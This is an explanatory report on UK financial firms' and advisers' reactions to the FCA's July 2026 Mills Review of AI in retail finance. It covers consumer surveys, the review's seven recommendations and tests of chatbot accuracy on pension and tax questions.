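# Industry and adviser reactions to the FCA's Mills Review of AI, July 2026

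## What the Mills Review proposed and what firms had told it

The Mills Review is a report on how artificial intelligence (AI) could change retail financial services in the United Kingdom by 2030 and beyond. Retail financial services are those that ordinary people and small businesses use, such as bank accounts, loans, insurance, pensions and investments. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how UK financial firms treat their customers and behave in markets, published the report on 6 July 2026. The report contains seven recommendations to the FCA's board but makes no rules. Pensions companies, investment and advice firms, banks, payments companies, technology suppliers and lawyers responded to the recommendations between July and December 2026. Many respondents sell something that the proposals would affect.

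Sheldon Mills, who led the review, joined the FCA in 2018 from the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator (Brown, *FCA names Sheldon Mills strategy and competition exec director*). He went on to oversee competition policy and the Consumer Duty, a broad consumer protection rule that comes up throughout the debate. Other people will have to carry out his recommendations, because he is leaving the FCA. Nazir, in *FCA executive Sheldon Mills to depart*, reported that he would step down after eight years, and Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, calls himself an "almost former regulator".

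The FCA's board asked Mills for the review. In late January 2026 he invited evidence through an engagement paper, the FCA's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* (2026), with questions about the technology, its effect on markets and firms, consumer trends and the future of regulation. Respondents had until 24 February. The law firm Linklaters complained in *UK FCA opens review into long term impact of AI* (2026) that this was "just four weeks". Mills wrote in the engagement paper that it would be premature to recommend major changes to regulation or law. The FCA said in its launch notice, *Mills Review to consider how AI will reshape retail financial services* (2026), that it planned no AI-specific regulation.

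Mills leaves every decision to the FCA's board and executive, and he words nearly all his proposals as things the FCA "should consider". In a reply that the FCA issued with the report, its chair, Ashley Alder, thanked him and said the recommendations built on work the regulator was already doing, but did not promise to adopt any of them.

### The rules that Mills started from

Mills tested several parts of the existing framework against AI, and the firms that responded to him use the same vocabulary.

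The regulatory perimeter is the boundary between activities that need FCA permission and those that do not. A business falls inside it when it carries on a specified activity, in relation to a specified product, "by way of business", which roughly means continuously and for commercial purposes. The same test applies whoever performs the activity, so a bank, an insurer, a technology company or, in Mills's own example, a dentist would need the same permission for the same work. HM Treasury, the finance ministry, draws the boundary, and the FCA can recommend that ministers move it. General-purpose AI tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the awkward case, because people ask them about money even though they were not built for finance.

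Advice is also distinct from guidance. Regulated advice is a personal recommendation on a financial product, based on the individual's circumstances, and only an authorised firm may give it by way of business. Guidance is information that helps a person decide without recommending a particular course. For example, explaining to a 60-year-old how she can draw an income from her pension is guidance, while telling her to move it into a particular fund is advice. Advice costs money, and only 9% of people use the traditional kind, according to Mills. The advice gap consists of the people who could benefit from advice but don't use it.

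Targeted support, the FCA's attempt to fill some of that gap, lets authorised firms make suggestions about pensions and investments to groups of consumers who share characteristics, without giving individual advice. A general-purpose AI tool works from whatever one person types into it, so its answer may be more personal than targeted support allows, and the company behind the tool may need no permission. Regulated firms told Mills they found this unfair.

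The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to be able to show that they do. The FCA groups these outcomes into four areas: products and services, price and value, consumer understanding, and consumer support. AI makes it harder to show good outcomes. A firm can record what an adviser told a customer at a meeting, but it is harder to show that the customer understood thousands of small decisions that software made for her over a year.

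The Senior Managers Regime holds individuals accountable as well as firms. Each firm makes named senior people, whom the FCA must approve, responsible for its main areas and records each person's responsibilities in a formal statement. They must then take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in their area. In a speech two days after the review's launch, Mills (2026), in *The FCA's long term review into AI and retail financial services*, asked what reasonable steps look like when the model a firm relies on updates weekly and contains components the firm does not control. He did not answer the question in the speech, and firms were still asking it after July.

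Rules on operational resilience also require firms to identify the services whose failure would seriously hurt customers or markets, and to set a limit on how long each could be down. If much of the sector depends on a supplier, such as a large cloud company, the Treasury can put that supplier's services to the sector under the regulators' direct oversight.

### The autonomy spectrum

Mills organises the report around a scale of five human roles, which he credits to *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues. The names can mislead because each describes what the person does, while the AI does the rest. Suppose a woman has £10,000 in a savings account that pays almost no interest.

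As an **operator**, she asks an AI tool to explain the terms of her account and does everything else herself. As a **collaborator**, she works through the alternatives with it. It compares accounts, she mentions that she may need the money in the spring, and it narrows the list. As a **consultant**, she lets the AI lead. It draws up a plan for switching and asks about her preferences, but she still decides. As an **approver**, she finds the application filled in and the transfer ready, and no money moves until she agrees. As an **observer**, she set her limits months ago, such as keeping £1,000 within reach and never locking money up for more than a year. The AI moves her savings whenever a better rate appears and leaves a log for her to read.

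In his January speech, Mills had described much the same future through "Sarah", a working parent in 2030 whose AI agent moves money to higher-rate savings, flags poor insurance renewals and switches her current account. At that point he used three stages (assistive, advisory and autonomous), and this was the version that respondents to the engagement paper saw.

The risks change along the scale. If the operator gets a wrong explanation, the problem is accuracy, and she can check it elsewhere before she acts. If the observer's money goes into an unsuitable account, the problem is whether the limits she set months earlier amount to consent, and who owes her compensation: the bank, the company that made the agent, or the company that made the underlying model. Mills thinks few parts of financial services will become entirely autonomous, and that high-stakes actions will keep more human control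 than routine and reversible ones.

His central finding is that the existing framework is sound but comes under strain as people become approvers and observers. He rates its main parts at each stage roughly as follows.

| | Operator | Collaborator | Consultant | Approver | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime | Works | Works | Works | More complex | Pressure point |
| Consumer Duty | Works | Works | Works | More complex | Pressure point |
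| Advice boundary and targeted support | Works | Works | More complex | Pressure point | Possible arbitrage |
| Regulatory perimeter | Works | More complex | Emerging pressure point | Pressure point | Possible mismatch |
| Operational resilience | More complex | More complex | More complex | Pressure point | Possible system-wide failure |

These are his team's judgements, not measurements. "Sound until the approver stage" is a fair description of the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty, but it is too generous for the perimeter and for operational resilience. At the perimeter, Mills sees trouble beginning once an AI tool helps someone compare options. For operational resilience, reliance on a few suppliers is a complication from the start. People already use AI to compare options, and firms already rely on a few suppliers for it. An AI tool that recommends a pension fund does much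 of what a financial adviser does, without needing access to anyone's bank account.

The "possible arbitrage" in the table is the risk that businesses avoid the costs of regulation by offering the equivalent of regulated advice outside the rules.

### The seven recommendations

In outline, Mills asks the FCA to consider the following:

1. **Secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter:** study how people use general-purpose AI tools for money decisions, and then change the guidance, propose a new boundary to government or leave things alone.
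2. **Strengthen system-wide coordination and oversight:** work more closely with other regulators at home and abroad, and prepare a joint response to AI failures that hit many firms at once.
3. **Monitor the transition to autonomous models and adapt regulatory frameworks:** track how far firms have moved along the spectrum and clarify how the existing rules apply to them.
4. **Scale up the FCA's AI Lab:** give the unit, through which firms already test AI with the regulator, the ability to assess models and systems for itself.
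5. **Enable the foundations for agentic finance:** lead work on how AI agents that act for customers should prove their identity and authority, and on who answers for them.
6. **Build and adopt an AI-enabled supervisory model:** use AI to watch firms and the wider market, with human supervisors still making the decisions.
7. **Develop a trusted public-interest financial capability service:** bring government, industry and consumer bodies together to create a free AI-enabled source of information and guidance.

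Only the first proposal, the perimeter review, has a timetable. Mills wants it finished within three to six months of his report, so between early October 2026 and early January 2027. He also suggests that the FCA ask government for stronger powers over activity outside the perimeter, which goes some way beyond what his January paper led people to expect. Most of the other work he describes could start under existing powers, at a pace the FCA chooses.

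### What consumers told Yonder

The case for acting soon rests partly on how the public already uses AI, and Mills thought the existing evidence on this was thin. The FCA commissioned a survey from the research company Yonder Consulting, which questioned 5,026 people online between 21 and 29 April 2026 for its *AI Consumer Research* (2026). All had a day-to-day bank account, as 98% of UK adults do, and Yonder used quotas to match the sample to that population on age, gender, ethnicity, region, housing tenure and ability to use the internet.

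A modest share of people use AI for their finances. Yonder found that 16% used an AI tool for at least one personal finance task, such as budgeting or reviewing a pension. Its headline gives this as a share of the 92% of people who do any such task, but the note beneath the same chart gives the base as all 5,026 respondents. The difference comes to about one percentage point. Asked separately about financial products, 17% of those who had shopped for or used one in the past year said AI had helped them. Yonder counted 900 people who had used AI in either way, about 18% of the sample.

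Of the people using AI for personal finance tasks, 72% had it summarise or simplify information. 61% had it suggest what they should do, which is much closer to advice, and 14% gave it ongoing access to their data, accounts or software. Among those who used AI when looking for a savings account, 75% compared its answer with other sources and 22% said they followed its suggestion. People could give more than one answer.

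To find out how much further people might go, Yonder showed each respondent one of five imagined services, covering money transfers between accounts, product switching, insurance, borrowing, or saving and investing. Each came in three versions. In the first the AI only makes recommendations. In the second it can act, but asks permission every time. In the third it acts alone, within instructions or goals that the customer has set. The share who would definitely or probably use the service, if it were available now, fell from 36% to 30% to 20%. (Yonder's versions do not line up exactly with Mills's five roles, though the second is close to the approver and the third to the observer.)

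Based on that last figure, the FCA said that a fifth of people, equivalent to 11 million UK adults, were likely to use AI that acts autonomously within pre-set goals. The figure measures stated willingness to use a product that respondents had just read about in a paragraph. Only 4% said they definitely would, 16% said they probably would, and 68% said they would not. Some coverage reported the 11 million as people already using such AI. The pensions site mallowstreet, in *AI used by third of recent pension and investment consumers*, more carefully described them as open to it. About 2% of Yonder's sample already give AI ongoing access for personal finance tasks, which is still some way from letting it act alone.

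The claim that about 26% of people trust general-purpose tools for financial advice also needs caution. Yonder asked a wider question, about how far such tools provide reliable financial information or advice, and nearly all of the 26% chose "somewhat reliable" over "completely reliable". More people (36%) disagreed that the tools were reliable, but among those who had used AI for their finances, 57% rated them somewhat or completely reliable.

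The finding that helps Mills most is that many people misunderstand their protections when an AI tool gets something wrong. Yonder asked respondents to imagine that they had used a general-purpose AI tool for advice about investment options. Only 40% knew that they would have no formal route to complain to the provider or take the case to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms. In the whole sample, 21% picked at least one protection that does not exist, compared with 41% of people who used AI for personal finance. Using the tools may make people more likely to believe in these protections, or people who already believe in them may be more willing to try the tools. The survey cannot separate the two explanations.

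### What the 140 submissions asked for

Mills received 140 written responses to the engagement paper and summarises them in an annex, without attributing views to particular organisations.

Respondents broadly supported the existing framework, and Mills reports that no firm argued for changing the accountability model of the Senior Managers Regime. This is somewhat weaker evidence than it sounds, because the FCA had told them at the outset that it planned no AI-specific regulation, and firms that have spent years building their compliance around the current rules have their own reasons to keep them.

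Firms wanted to know how those rules apply. They asked what would count as proof that each customer understood their journey and got fair value when an AI system personalises every journey. They also asked whether consent given once still counts when the system acts continuously. Firms wanted guidance on the reasonable steps expected of senior managers too, and said this guidance would give them more confidence to adopt autonomous systems.

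Respondents were also worried about AI tools that fall outside regulation. Mills had asked whether such tools could provide services equivalent to regulated ones, and respondents described uneven competition and gaps in consumer protection. Regulated firms said that the rules held them back from offering the kind of personalised help that AI platforms give freely. Consumer advisers reported cases of people who had already made poor decisions based on inaccurate or incomplete AI answers. Citizens Advice, a charity that also gives regulated debt advice, wrote in its submission, *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services*, that more and more people were using and trusting chatbots for financial advice, and that the advice could lack nuance.

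Firms expect to remain responsible for what happens to their customers, yet many told Mills that they have little visibility of, or control over, the models they buy. They also depend on a small group of mostly American models and a handful of cloud companies, so switching supplier helps only a little. Respondents agreed much less about competition. Some thought AI would make it cheaper to start a financial firm, while others thought it would make the large incumbents' data and capital even more important.

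The annex gives a few percentages, but Mills does not explain how his team arrived at them, so they are best not relied on. He writes that faster progress was expected "particularly among around 41% of technology providers and more digitally advanced firms", that 71% of firms felt strongly negative about the absence of a data feedback loop, and that there was "around 75% certainty" that markets would fragment. The last figure could mean that three-quarters of respondents expected fragmentation, or that respondents on average thought it 75% likely.

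Individual submissions show the reasoning more clearly. The CFA Institute's *Response to the FCA's Review into the long-term impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) makes most of the common requests in a few pages. The institute is a not-for-profit association of more than 190,000 investment professionals. It runs the CFA qualification, so it has a stake in the professional standards it describes as "core infrastructure" for AI.

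It supported the FCA's decision not to create a separate AI rulebook, and asked for guidance on how the Consumer Duty's four outcomes apply to AI services. On the perimeter, it argued that treatment should depend on what an AI system does for consumers in practice, regardless of how its maker labels it. It warned of "advice by architecture", where an app might score products for suitability, or steer each user towards particular ones, without ever making a "recommendation" in the legal sense. The customer would be led to a product as if by an adviser, but without the protections that come with advice.

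In discussing opaque models, the institute cited a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, in which 84% of firms had someone accountable for their AI framework and 46% said they only partially understood the AI they used, often because it came from a third party. If both percentages describe the same set of firms, at least 30% had a named person in charge of technology that the firm did not fully understand. The institute wanted senior managers in that position to show that they had a working knowledge of a system's purpose, limits and ways of failing, and that they had challenged the supplier. It also wanted every firm to have one identifiable point of responsibility for what finally happens to the customer, and stricter governance as systems gain autonomy.

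The institute cited the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which in January 2026 had urged the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how the consumer protection and senior manager rules apply to AI. In his third recommendation, Mills also asks the FCA to clarify how senior managers can demonstrate reasonable steps, but he does not define them himself. The FCA said in July that it would publish examples of good and poor AI practice later in 2026.

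## Pensions firms: Broadstone's warning and Lumera's conditions

Broadstone and Lumera were among the first pensions businesses to comment on the Mills Review. Their statements appeared in Actuarial Post's *Comments on FCAs landmark review of AI in financial services* when the review came out in July 2026. Broadstone is a consultancy that advises employers and pension trustees and helps them run their schemes. Lumera sells software that pension and life insurance companies use to administer their policies. Both firms see a place for AI in pensions, but their concerns differ.

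David Brooks, Broadstone's head of policy, warns that pension mistakes are harder to undo than choosing a poor savings account, because someone who gives up a valuable pension right usually cannot get it back. He says generative AI adds to the danger because it is "excellent at sounding authoritative, but not always at being right". He says people should treat AI as a starting point and then turn to professional guidance, their scheme's own information or regulated advice. He also thinks improving public understanding of AI's limits will matter just as much as improving the technology.

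Sami Saadaoui, a senior AI architect at Lumera, is more hopeful. He thinks AI could encourage people to pay more into their pensions and help them merge pots from different jobs and make better decisions at retirement. But providers must first unify their data, automate their main processes and build platforms that can adapt to changes such as pensions dashboards, the online services meant to show people all their pensions in one place. If a provider keeps a customer's contributions in one system and the terms of her 1990s policy in a scanned letter, even a very good model will give her a poor answer. Saadaoui wants AI to add to the expertise of pensions staff without replacing it. He also wants regulation to evolve alongside innovation, though he names no rule he would change.

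Neither man offered figures, and each firm's advice suits its business. Broadstone earns its fees from professional expertise, and Lumera's three conditions closely match what a pensions software company sells.

The main difference is that Brooks is concerned with savers using ChatGPT at home, where no pension provider can supervise them, while Saadaoui is concerned with providers' own systems. Even if a provider did everything Saadaoui recommends, its customers could still take their questions to a chatbot without access to their records. A provider with muddled data would also give bad answers to customers who understood AI's limits perfectly.

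The two problems overlap because chatbots read what pension schemes publish, so schemes can fix some chatbot errors themselves. Quietroom, a company that writes communications for pension schemes, tested Operator, an AI agent that OpenAI launched in 2025, on UK scheme websites. According to Pensions Age's *AI tools repeatedly give wrong answers on pensions, research finds*, Quietroom asked it when a deferred member (someone who has left the scheme's employer but not yet drawn the pension) could retire. Operator gave the wrong answer because it could not properly read text inside boxes that expand when clicked. Quietroom recommends writing content that both people and AI tools can follow, which is close to the service it sells.

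Quietroom also said that about 70% of people accept AI search summaries without checking the sources, according to Corporate Adviser's *AI-powered search tools struggle with pension content but most trust answers*. This seems to conflict with Yonder's finding that 75% of people who used AI to look for a savings account compared its answer with something else. People may take more care when choosing a product than when looking up a fact.

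### How AI tools do on UK money questions

Several organisations have tested Brooks's claim that AI can be convincing but wrong. They marked the answers in very different ways, which probably explains most of the gap between their headline figures.

In September 2025, the consumer organisation Which? put 40 questions to six AI tools, covering money and other subjects such as broadband. One question deliberately gave the annual allowance for ISAs, the UK's tax-free savings accounts, as £25,000 instead of £20,000. Which? found that ChatGPT did not notice the error. In 2026, Which? tested the free versions of five tools with 15 common questions on personal finance alone. Its researchers marked each answer out of 20 for each of accuracy, honesty, relevance, clarity and ethical responsibility.

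| Tool | 2025 score | 2026 score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 69% | 68% |
| Copilot | 68% | 66% |
| Google AI Overviews (summaries above search results) | 70% | 63% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 60% |
| Perplexity | 71% | 60% |
| Meta AI | 55% | not tested |

All five tools tested both times scored lower in 2026, but the questions had changed, so the drop does not mean that the tools got worse. Accuracy rates, which are different from these scores, ranged in 2026 from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini.

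In the 2026 test, a question about how much the state pension is worth was among the three that the tools answered best. But when Which? asked how to trace a lost pension, ChatGPT referred it to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists. Copilot and Google's summaries gave capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024.

Google objected that 15 queries were not a representative sample, which is fair. OpenAI said that its own tests, with web search switched on, had produced different results, and it pointed to improvements in newer models such as GPT-5.5. Which? did not publish the model versions behind the scores, so its table can't settle whether those improvements help. (It also sells a money guidance subscription, and it framed the exercise as a contest between chatbots and its own journalists.)

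PensionBee ran the test that bears most directly on Brooks's claim. The company combines customers' old pensions into one online plan, so it competes with chatbots for savers' attention. Actuarial Post's *One in ten AI pension answers could be potentially harmful* reports the results, which PensionBee published in October 2026. Human testers used fresh accounts to put 45 pension questions three times each to the free versions of Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and collected 539 answers. Two experts marked every answer for accuracy, on a three-point scale, and for potential harm. An answer was potentially harmful if a saver who followed it could lose money or make an irreversible mistake.

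The chatbots did well on accuracy, with 89% of answers scoring at least two out of three and 72% scoring full marks. But PensionBee judged 57 answers, or 11%, potentially harmful, and 33 of those were broadly accurate or better but left something out. One tester asked whether a large bonus could go into a pension this year. The chatbot explained "carry forward", which lets people use up allowances from earlier years, but did not mention that tax relief on personal contributions stops at 100% of UK earnings. A saver who relied on that answer could pay in more than she gets relief on.

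The headline figure of one in ten slightly understates the problem. Around 11% of answers fell short on accuracy, and another 33 were accurate but potentially harmful. In total, roughly one answer in six was inaccurate, potentially harmful or both.

The chatbots were also inconsistent. A chatbot asked the same question three times had only a 48% chance of getting full marks every time. Eight questions accounted for two-thirds of the warnings about potential harm. Answers about paying into a pension or taking money out scored above 96% for accuracy, higher than answers about major life events. For questions implying that the person was short of money, potentially harmful answers outnumbered inaccurate ones by about three to one.

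Saturn's results look much worse than PensionBee's. Saturn, which sells AI software to more than 750 financial advice firms, published *Artificial Authority* (2026) in September. It tested 18 models on 121 questions about pensions, tax, debt, mortgages and other money matters, and asked each question five times. The models failed 57% of the time on average. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, gives the reason for much of the difference. Saturn passed an answer only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline, so an answer with five of six required points failed just as one that invented a tax rule did.

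In Randall's breakdown, missing figures, limits or deadlines accounted for 18.4% of failures, and other kinds of incompleteness for 37.1%. If each failure is counted once, about a quarter of all answers failed for reasons other than incompleteness. Made-up rules were 6.1% of failures, or between 3% and 4% of all answers. Many of the failed answers were therefore correct but incomplete, so "AI is wrong 57% of the time" is a poor summary. PensionBee's results suggest that incomplete answers can still cost savers money.

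Saturn's models passed 54% of the easiest questions, which needed no calculation, but only 12% of the hardest, which combined several tax rules with exact figures. Claude Haiku 4.5, a free model, got one pension tax rule wrong in a way that could have cost a saver £17,500, according to Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time*.

Saturn is also the only one of these testers to give results by model version, so its results are the best guide to whether newer models do better. Claude Opus 5, a paid model running in its reasoning mode, failed least often, at 39%. ChatGPT 5.6 Luna failed 58% of the time, Grok 4.5 59%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73% and Claude Haiku 4.5 82%. Paid models failed 49% of the time and free ones 63%. Newer models generally did better than older ones, according to the Chinese news site 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), which drew on a Financial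 Times report about the test.

The improvement is probably real, but the test can't show how much comes from age. Claude Haiku 4.5 is small and cheap as well as older, while Claude Opus 5 is large and was given time to reason. A newer version number doesn't guarantee good results, since Gemini 3.5 Flash failed 99% of the hardest questions, and even Claude Opus 5 failed 67%. AI companies replace their models every few months, so these rankings will soon be out of date.

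The fact-checking charity Full Fact, which has nothing to sell to savers, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, on general subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Its staff marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes many reliable answers, but also old information presented as current and rules for one part of the UK presented as if they covered all of it. The money tests found similar faults, so firms with something to gain do not seem to have invented them.

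Academic work from the United States is more favourable to AI. Vereckey reports in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* (MIT Sloan School of Management) that AI advice encourages people to save more, spread their investments and take less risk as they age. It is poor at dealing with shocks such as losing a job. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that questions written by women or by people who know less about finance led to recommendations that would build less wealth. Broad principles such as diversification are much the same in any country. In the UK tests, AI tools mostly made mistakes on details, such as this year's tax rate or the conditions attached to an allowance, and pensions involve many such details.

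So Brooks's description of the technology holds up. As Randall notes, Saturn also found that wrong answers came in the same fluent, authoritative tone as right ones. Brooks's remedy is harder to defend. Savers who know that chatbots make mistakes can check the facts they are given, but they can't easily check for a missing fact unless they know it exists. Consulting a professional afterwards would solve this. Actuarial Post's *Expert backed AI earns pension savers trust* reports a survey by Scottish Widows, a large pension provider, in which 31% said they would take AI-based information about a big financial decision to a financial adviser, and 24% said they would speak to their pension provider. It seems that many others would treat the chatbot as the finishing point.

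### An invented example: merging a pot with a guarantee

Suppose a 64-year-old woman has £100,000 in a pension she took out in the early 1990s and plans to buy an annuity, which turns a pension pot into an income for life. Her policy has a guaranteed annuity rate of 9%, meaning the provider promised when it sold the policy to convert her pot at that rate, whatever the market offers when she retires. Suppose also that the market now pays 7%.

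She asks a free chatbot whether to merge this pot with her newer workplace pension. It replies that one pot is easier to keep track of, that newer pensions often charge less, and that she should compare fees before moving anything. All of this is true, but the chatbot doesn't mention guarantees, and she doesn't think to ask about them.

Her £100,000 pot buys £9,000 a year if she stays, but only £7,000 if she transfers and then buys an annuity at the market rate. By transferring, she loses £2,000 a year before tax for life, or £40,000 over 20 years. She would need about £128,600 to buy £9,000 a year at the market rate, so the guarantee is worth about £28,600, which may not show up in the pot's stated value.

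Giving up a guarantee can still make sense. Some guarantees apply only at a particular age, or pay nothing to a spouse after the customer dies. Someone in poor health might do better with the cash. A good answer would tell the customer to ask her provider about guarantees first, and then to compare options on the same terms.

In this case UK law would probably require her to take advice before transferring. PensionBee's experts marked chatbots down for omitting that anyone who transfers a defined benefit pension (one that promises a set income, usually linked to salary) worth more than £30,000 must take regulated advice. The rule comes from the Pension Schemes Act 2015 and applies to "safeguarded benefits", which include guaranteed annuity rates. Her old provider would have to check that she had taken advice from an authorised adviser before transferring her money to a pension without the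 guarantee. She would not have to follow the advice, but she would at least learn about the £2,000.

The protection does not cover pots at or below the threshold. A man with a £30,000 pot on the same terms would lose £600 a year, and his provider would only have to send him a warning about what he was giving up. Many other pension decisions don't require advice either. People can pay too much into a pension, or draw too much out of an ordinary pot in one tax year, relying only on a chatbot's answer.

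The example supports Saadaoui's argument as well as Brooks's. The chatbot could not have taken the guarantee into account unless she mentioned it, whereas her provider has it on file. An AI assistant run by that provider could warn her as soon as she brought up a transfer, but if it cannot read the policy terms, for example because they exist only on paper, it would do no better than ChatGPT.

### PensionBee's challenge to other providers

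By August, the argument among pensions firms had moved on to why so few providers offer such an assistant. On 13 August, PensionBee co-founder Jonathan Lister Parsons addressed those providers directly in *The AI ship has sailed* (Lister Parsons, 2026). He begins with the government's Financial Services AI Adoption Plan of 14 July. In his reading, the plan identified the industry's problem, which is that consumers routinely ask general-purpose AI tools about financial decisions but can't get equivalent features from their own regulated providers.

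Lister Parsons, whose article's full title describes pension providers as "still sitting on the shore", thinks the Mills Review explains why that gap exists and what needs to change. He thinks most boardrooms have misread it by treating it only as a signal about future regulation. He also sees it as confirmation that customers have already changed their behaviour and that much of the industry has not kept up.

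Lister Parsons's message that customers won't wait is sharper than Saadaoui's, though the two are compatible. Saadaoui lists what providers need to put right before AI can reach its full potential, and a provider could easily take that as a reason to spend several years on its data. Brooks would probably reply that a quick answer doesn't help a saver if it is bad.

"Routinely" is a strong word for the evidence, however. Only 16% of Yonder's sample had used AI for any personal finance task. Marchant (2026) reported in *FCA: One third of consumers using AI for pension advice* that 5% of respondents had looked for pension advice in the past year, and that 29% of those had used AI. That is about 70 people out of 5,000, which is enough to show that some people use AI for pension advice, but too few to measure the habit with any precision.

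The idea that customers would welcome AI from a provider is better supported. Scottish Widows found that 30% of people trust AI tools to help with their pension, and that 80% of that group, or about a quarter of everyone, trust AI from regulated financial experts. Scottish Widows and PensionBee both have a commercial interest in being those experts.

While Mills was still working on his review, Actuarial Post's *AI til I die the rise of ChatGPT etc in retirement planning* argued that AI was replacing guidance but not regulated advice, which humans still provided. On that view, a chatbot was mainly a quicker way to read the rules. PensionBee's October test weakened this view, because many of the harmful answers got the rules wrong. Becky O'Connor, PensionBee's head of pensions, still thought AI could help bridge the advice gap, but she compared using chatbots for pension advice to Russian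 roulette.

The AI companies that replied to Which? pointed to their warnings and their advice to consult a professional. In November, PensionBee said these disclaimers would not protect savers from potentially harmful guidance, according to Actuarial Post's *AI disclaimers are no substitute for consumer protection*. The company asked regulators for practical safeguards and for oversight of AI companies that give people personalised financial guidance.

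## Investment and advice firms on the advice gap

Investment and advice firms mostly welcomed the Mills Review, hoping AI will let them help people who do not pay for advice today. Investment Week's *FCA's AI review welcomed as opportunity to close 'advice gap'* (2026) reported on 6 July that wealth and advice leaders particularly liked the parts about cutting the cost of advice and offering other forms of guidance. Financial advisers expressed similar views two days later in Professional Adviser's *AI review to 'make retirement planning more accessible'* (2026), but also raised compliance problems with the large technology companies. TheCityUK, which represents the UK's financial and professional services industry, had already argued in *Our response to the FCA AI in retail financial services review* (2026) that "always-on, low-cost support" could narrow the gap considerably.

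### Whether cheaper advice would reach more people

Advice is expensive largely because it takes a lot of a qualified person's time. The adviser collects facts about the client, researches products and writes a suitability report, which explains why the recommendation suits that client. Someone then checks the file. Saturn sells software for this work. Before the review came out, its co-founder, Amal Jolly, told Nazir in *Saturn co-founder* that a suitability report can take months in the UK and a day in the United States. Jolly blamed both the way the UK implements regulation and the way firms use technology.

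A hypothetical example shows how much difference such savings might make. Suppose advising a new client takes 12 hours at £150 an hour, for a total of £1,800. If AI cuts the work to eight hours and the firm passes on the whole saving, the price falls to £1,200. Someone investing £200,000 would then pay 0.6% of that sum instead of 0.9%. Someone investing £20,000 would still pay 6%, and would probably still decline the advice.

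Dynamic Planner (2026), which sells software to advice firms, has the best figures on what is happening inside them. It commissioned an online survey of almost 700 advice professionals in the first quarter of the year, which found that 41% were using AI, up from 28% in 2025, and that the average adviser served 134 clients, up from 118. The survey cannot show that AI caused the increase in clients. Even if it did, and the number of advisers stayed the same and every extra client was new to advice, the share of people using traditional advice would rise from the 9% that Mills gives to a little over 10%.

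Making advisers faster would therefore leave most of the gap open. To reach many more people, firms would need services that most customers can use without taking up an adviser's time. Some may have started to offer them, as one in ten respondents told Dynamic Planner that they serve clients through a chatbot or AI agent. The company describes this as one in ten firms. A chatbot that only books review meetings would presumably count, so the figure doesn't show how many use one to give anything close to advice.

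Firms may also keep the savings from AI. Ben Goss, Dynamic Planner's chief executive, said in Portfolio Adviser's *‘An essential guiding light for firms’* that agentic AI could help advice firms "serve more clients more profitably". Mills warns that consumers will benefit from these productivity gains only if firms stay accountable and markets stay competitive enough that firms pass the gains on.

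In a survey of 175 advisers covered by Financial Reporter's *Advisers say clients are using AI tools to support advice*, 63% said clients were using AI tools in relation to their advice, most often to prepare questions for meetings. Half said clients used the tools to check advice they had already received, and only 2% had lost business to AI. This is reassuring for advisers, but the survey offers little evidence about people who have never had an adviser.

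### Fidelity, Quilter and their surveys

Marianna Hunt, a personal finance specialist at the fund manager and investment platform Fidelity International, wants financial institutions to be able to do more for customers who don't take advice. In a statement in IFA Magazine's *Industry reacts as FCA publishes Mills Review into impact of AI*, she says targeted support is a way for providers to give clearer nudges at important moments. She says the quality of online information varies widely, and that people need help they can trust, whether from an adviser or a digital tool.

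Her statement was mostly written before the review. Georg Bauer, a colleague at Fidelity, had said nearly the same thing, often word for word, when Fidelity released a survey of investors in June. Her statement is therefore much better evidence of what Fidelity already wanted from the FCA than of what it thinks of Mills's seven recommendations. Fidelity would also be one of the providers doing the nudging.

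Fidelity's survey included 1,000 UK retail investors. According to IFA Magazine's *One in four UK retail investors now use AI*, 23% used generative AI to help inform investment decisions. The share was 36% among those aged 18 to 34 and 5% among those over 55. Portfolio Adviser reported the 36% differently, as the share of AI users who were aged 18 to 34. Because 40% of respondents used an adviser or wealth manager, the survey is a poor guide to people in the advice gap, many of whom have no investments.

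Sam Christopher, proposition director at the wealth manager Quilter, drew on research into how much people would let AI do. Quilter's *What was Boring Money’s involvement?* explains that Boring Money, an investment research company, ran 11 focus groups and surveyed 2,002 UK adults for Quilter. Quilter's *Mills Review underlines importance of AI accountability and oversight* (2026) reports that 42% of savers and investors would be comfortable with AI explaining financial concepts, and 24% with it recommending investments. Nearly half of consumers said they would trust AI more for financial decisions if a regulated provider guaranteed the information's accuracy.

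Christopher concludes that people currently see AI as a way to understand their finances better, and that regulated firms have an opportunity to take the lead. The first conclusion fits the survey but may not hold for long. In August, Quilter's *How to use AI safely when it comes to personal finances* (2026) reported that 22% already gave AI personal information to get more accurate recommendations. On the second, respondents were reacting to a guarantee they could not buy. Quilter did not propose terms for one, so a firm offering it would have to decide whether it covered missing facts as well as wrong ones, and how much to pay a customer who lost money.

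The Investment Association, whose 250 member firms manage £10 trillion, commissioned a poll from the research company Opinium in June. The respondents seem much more enthusiastic than those in the other two polls.

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 1,000 UK retail investors | 23% use generative AI to inform investment decisions |
| Quilter and Boring Money | Savers and investors among 2,002 UK adults | 24% comfortable with AI recommending investments |
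| Opinium and the Investment Association | 836 UK retail investors | 54% have used AI for information about investing |

The figures differ partly because they come from different questions. Opinium's 54% includes anyone who has ever used AI to look something up, such as the meaning of a financial term. In Opinium's *AI and Investing*, only 25% of investors say they would go to AI for information today, which is close to Fidelity's figure.

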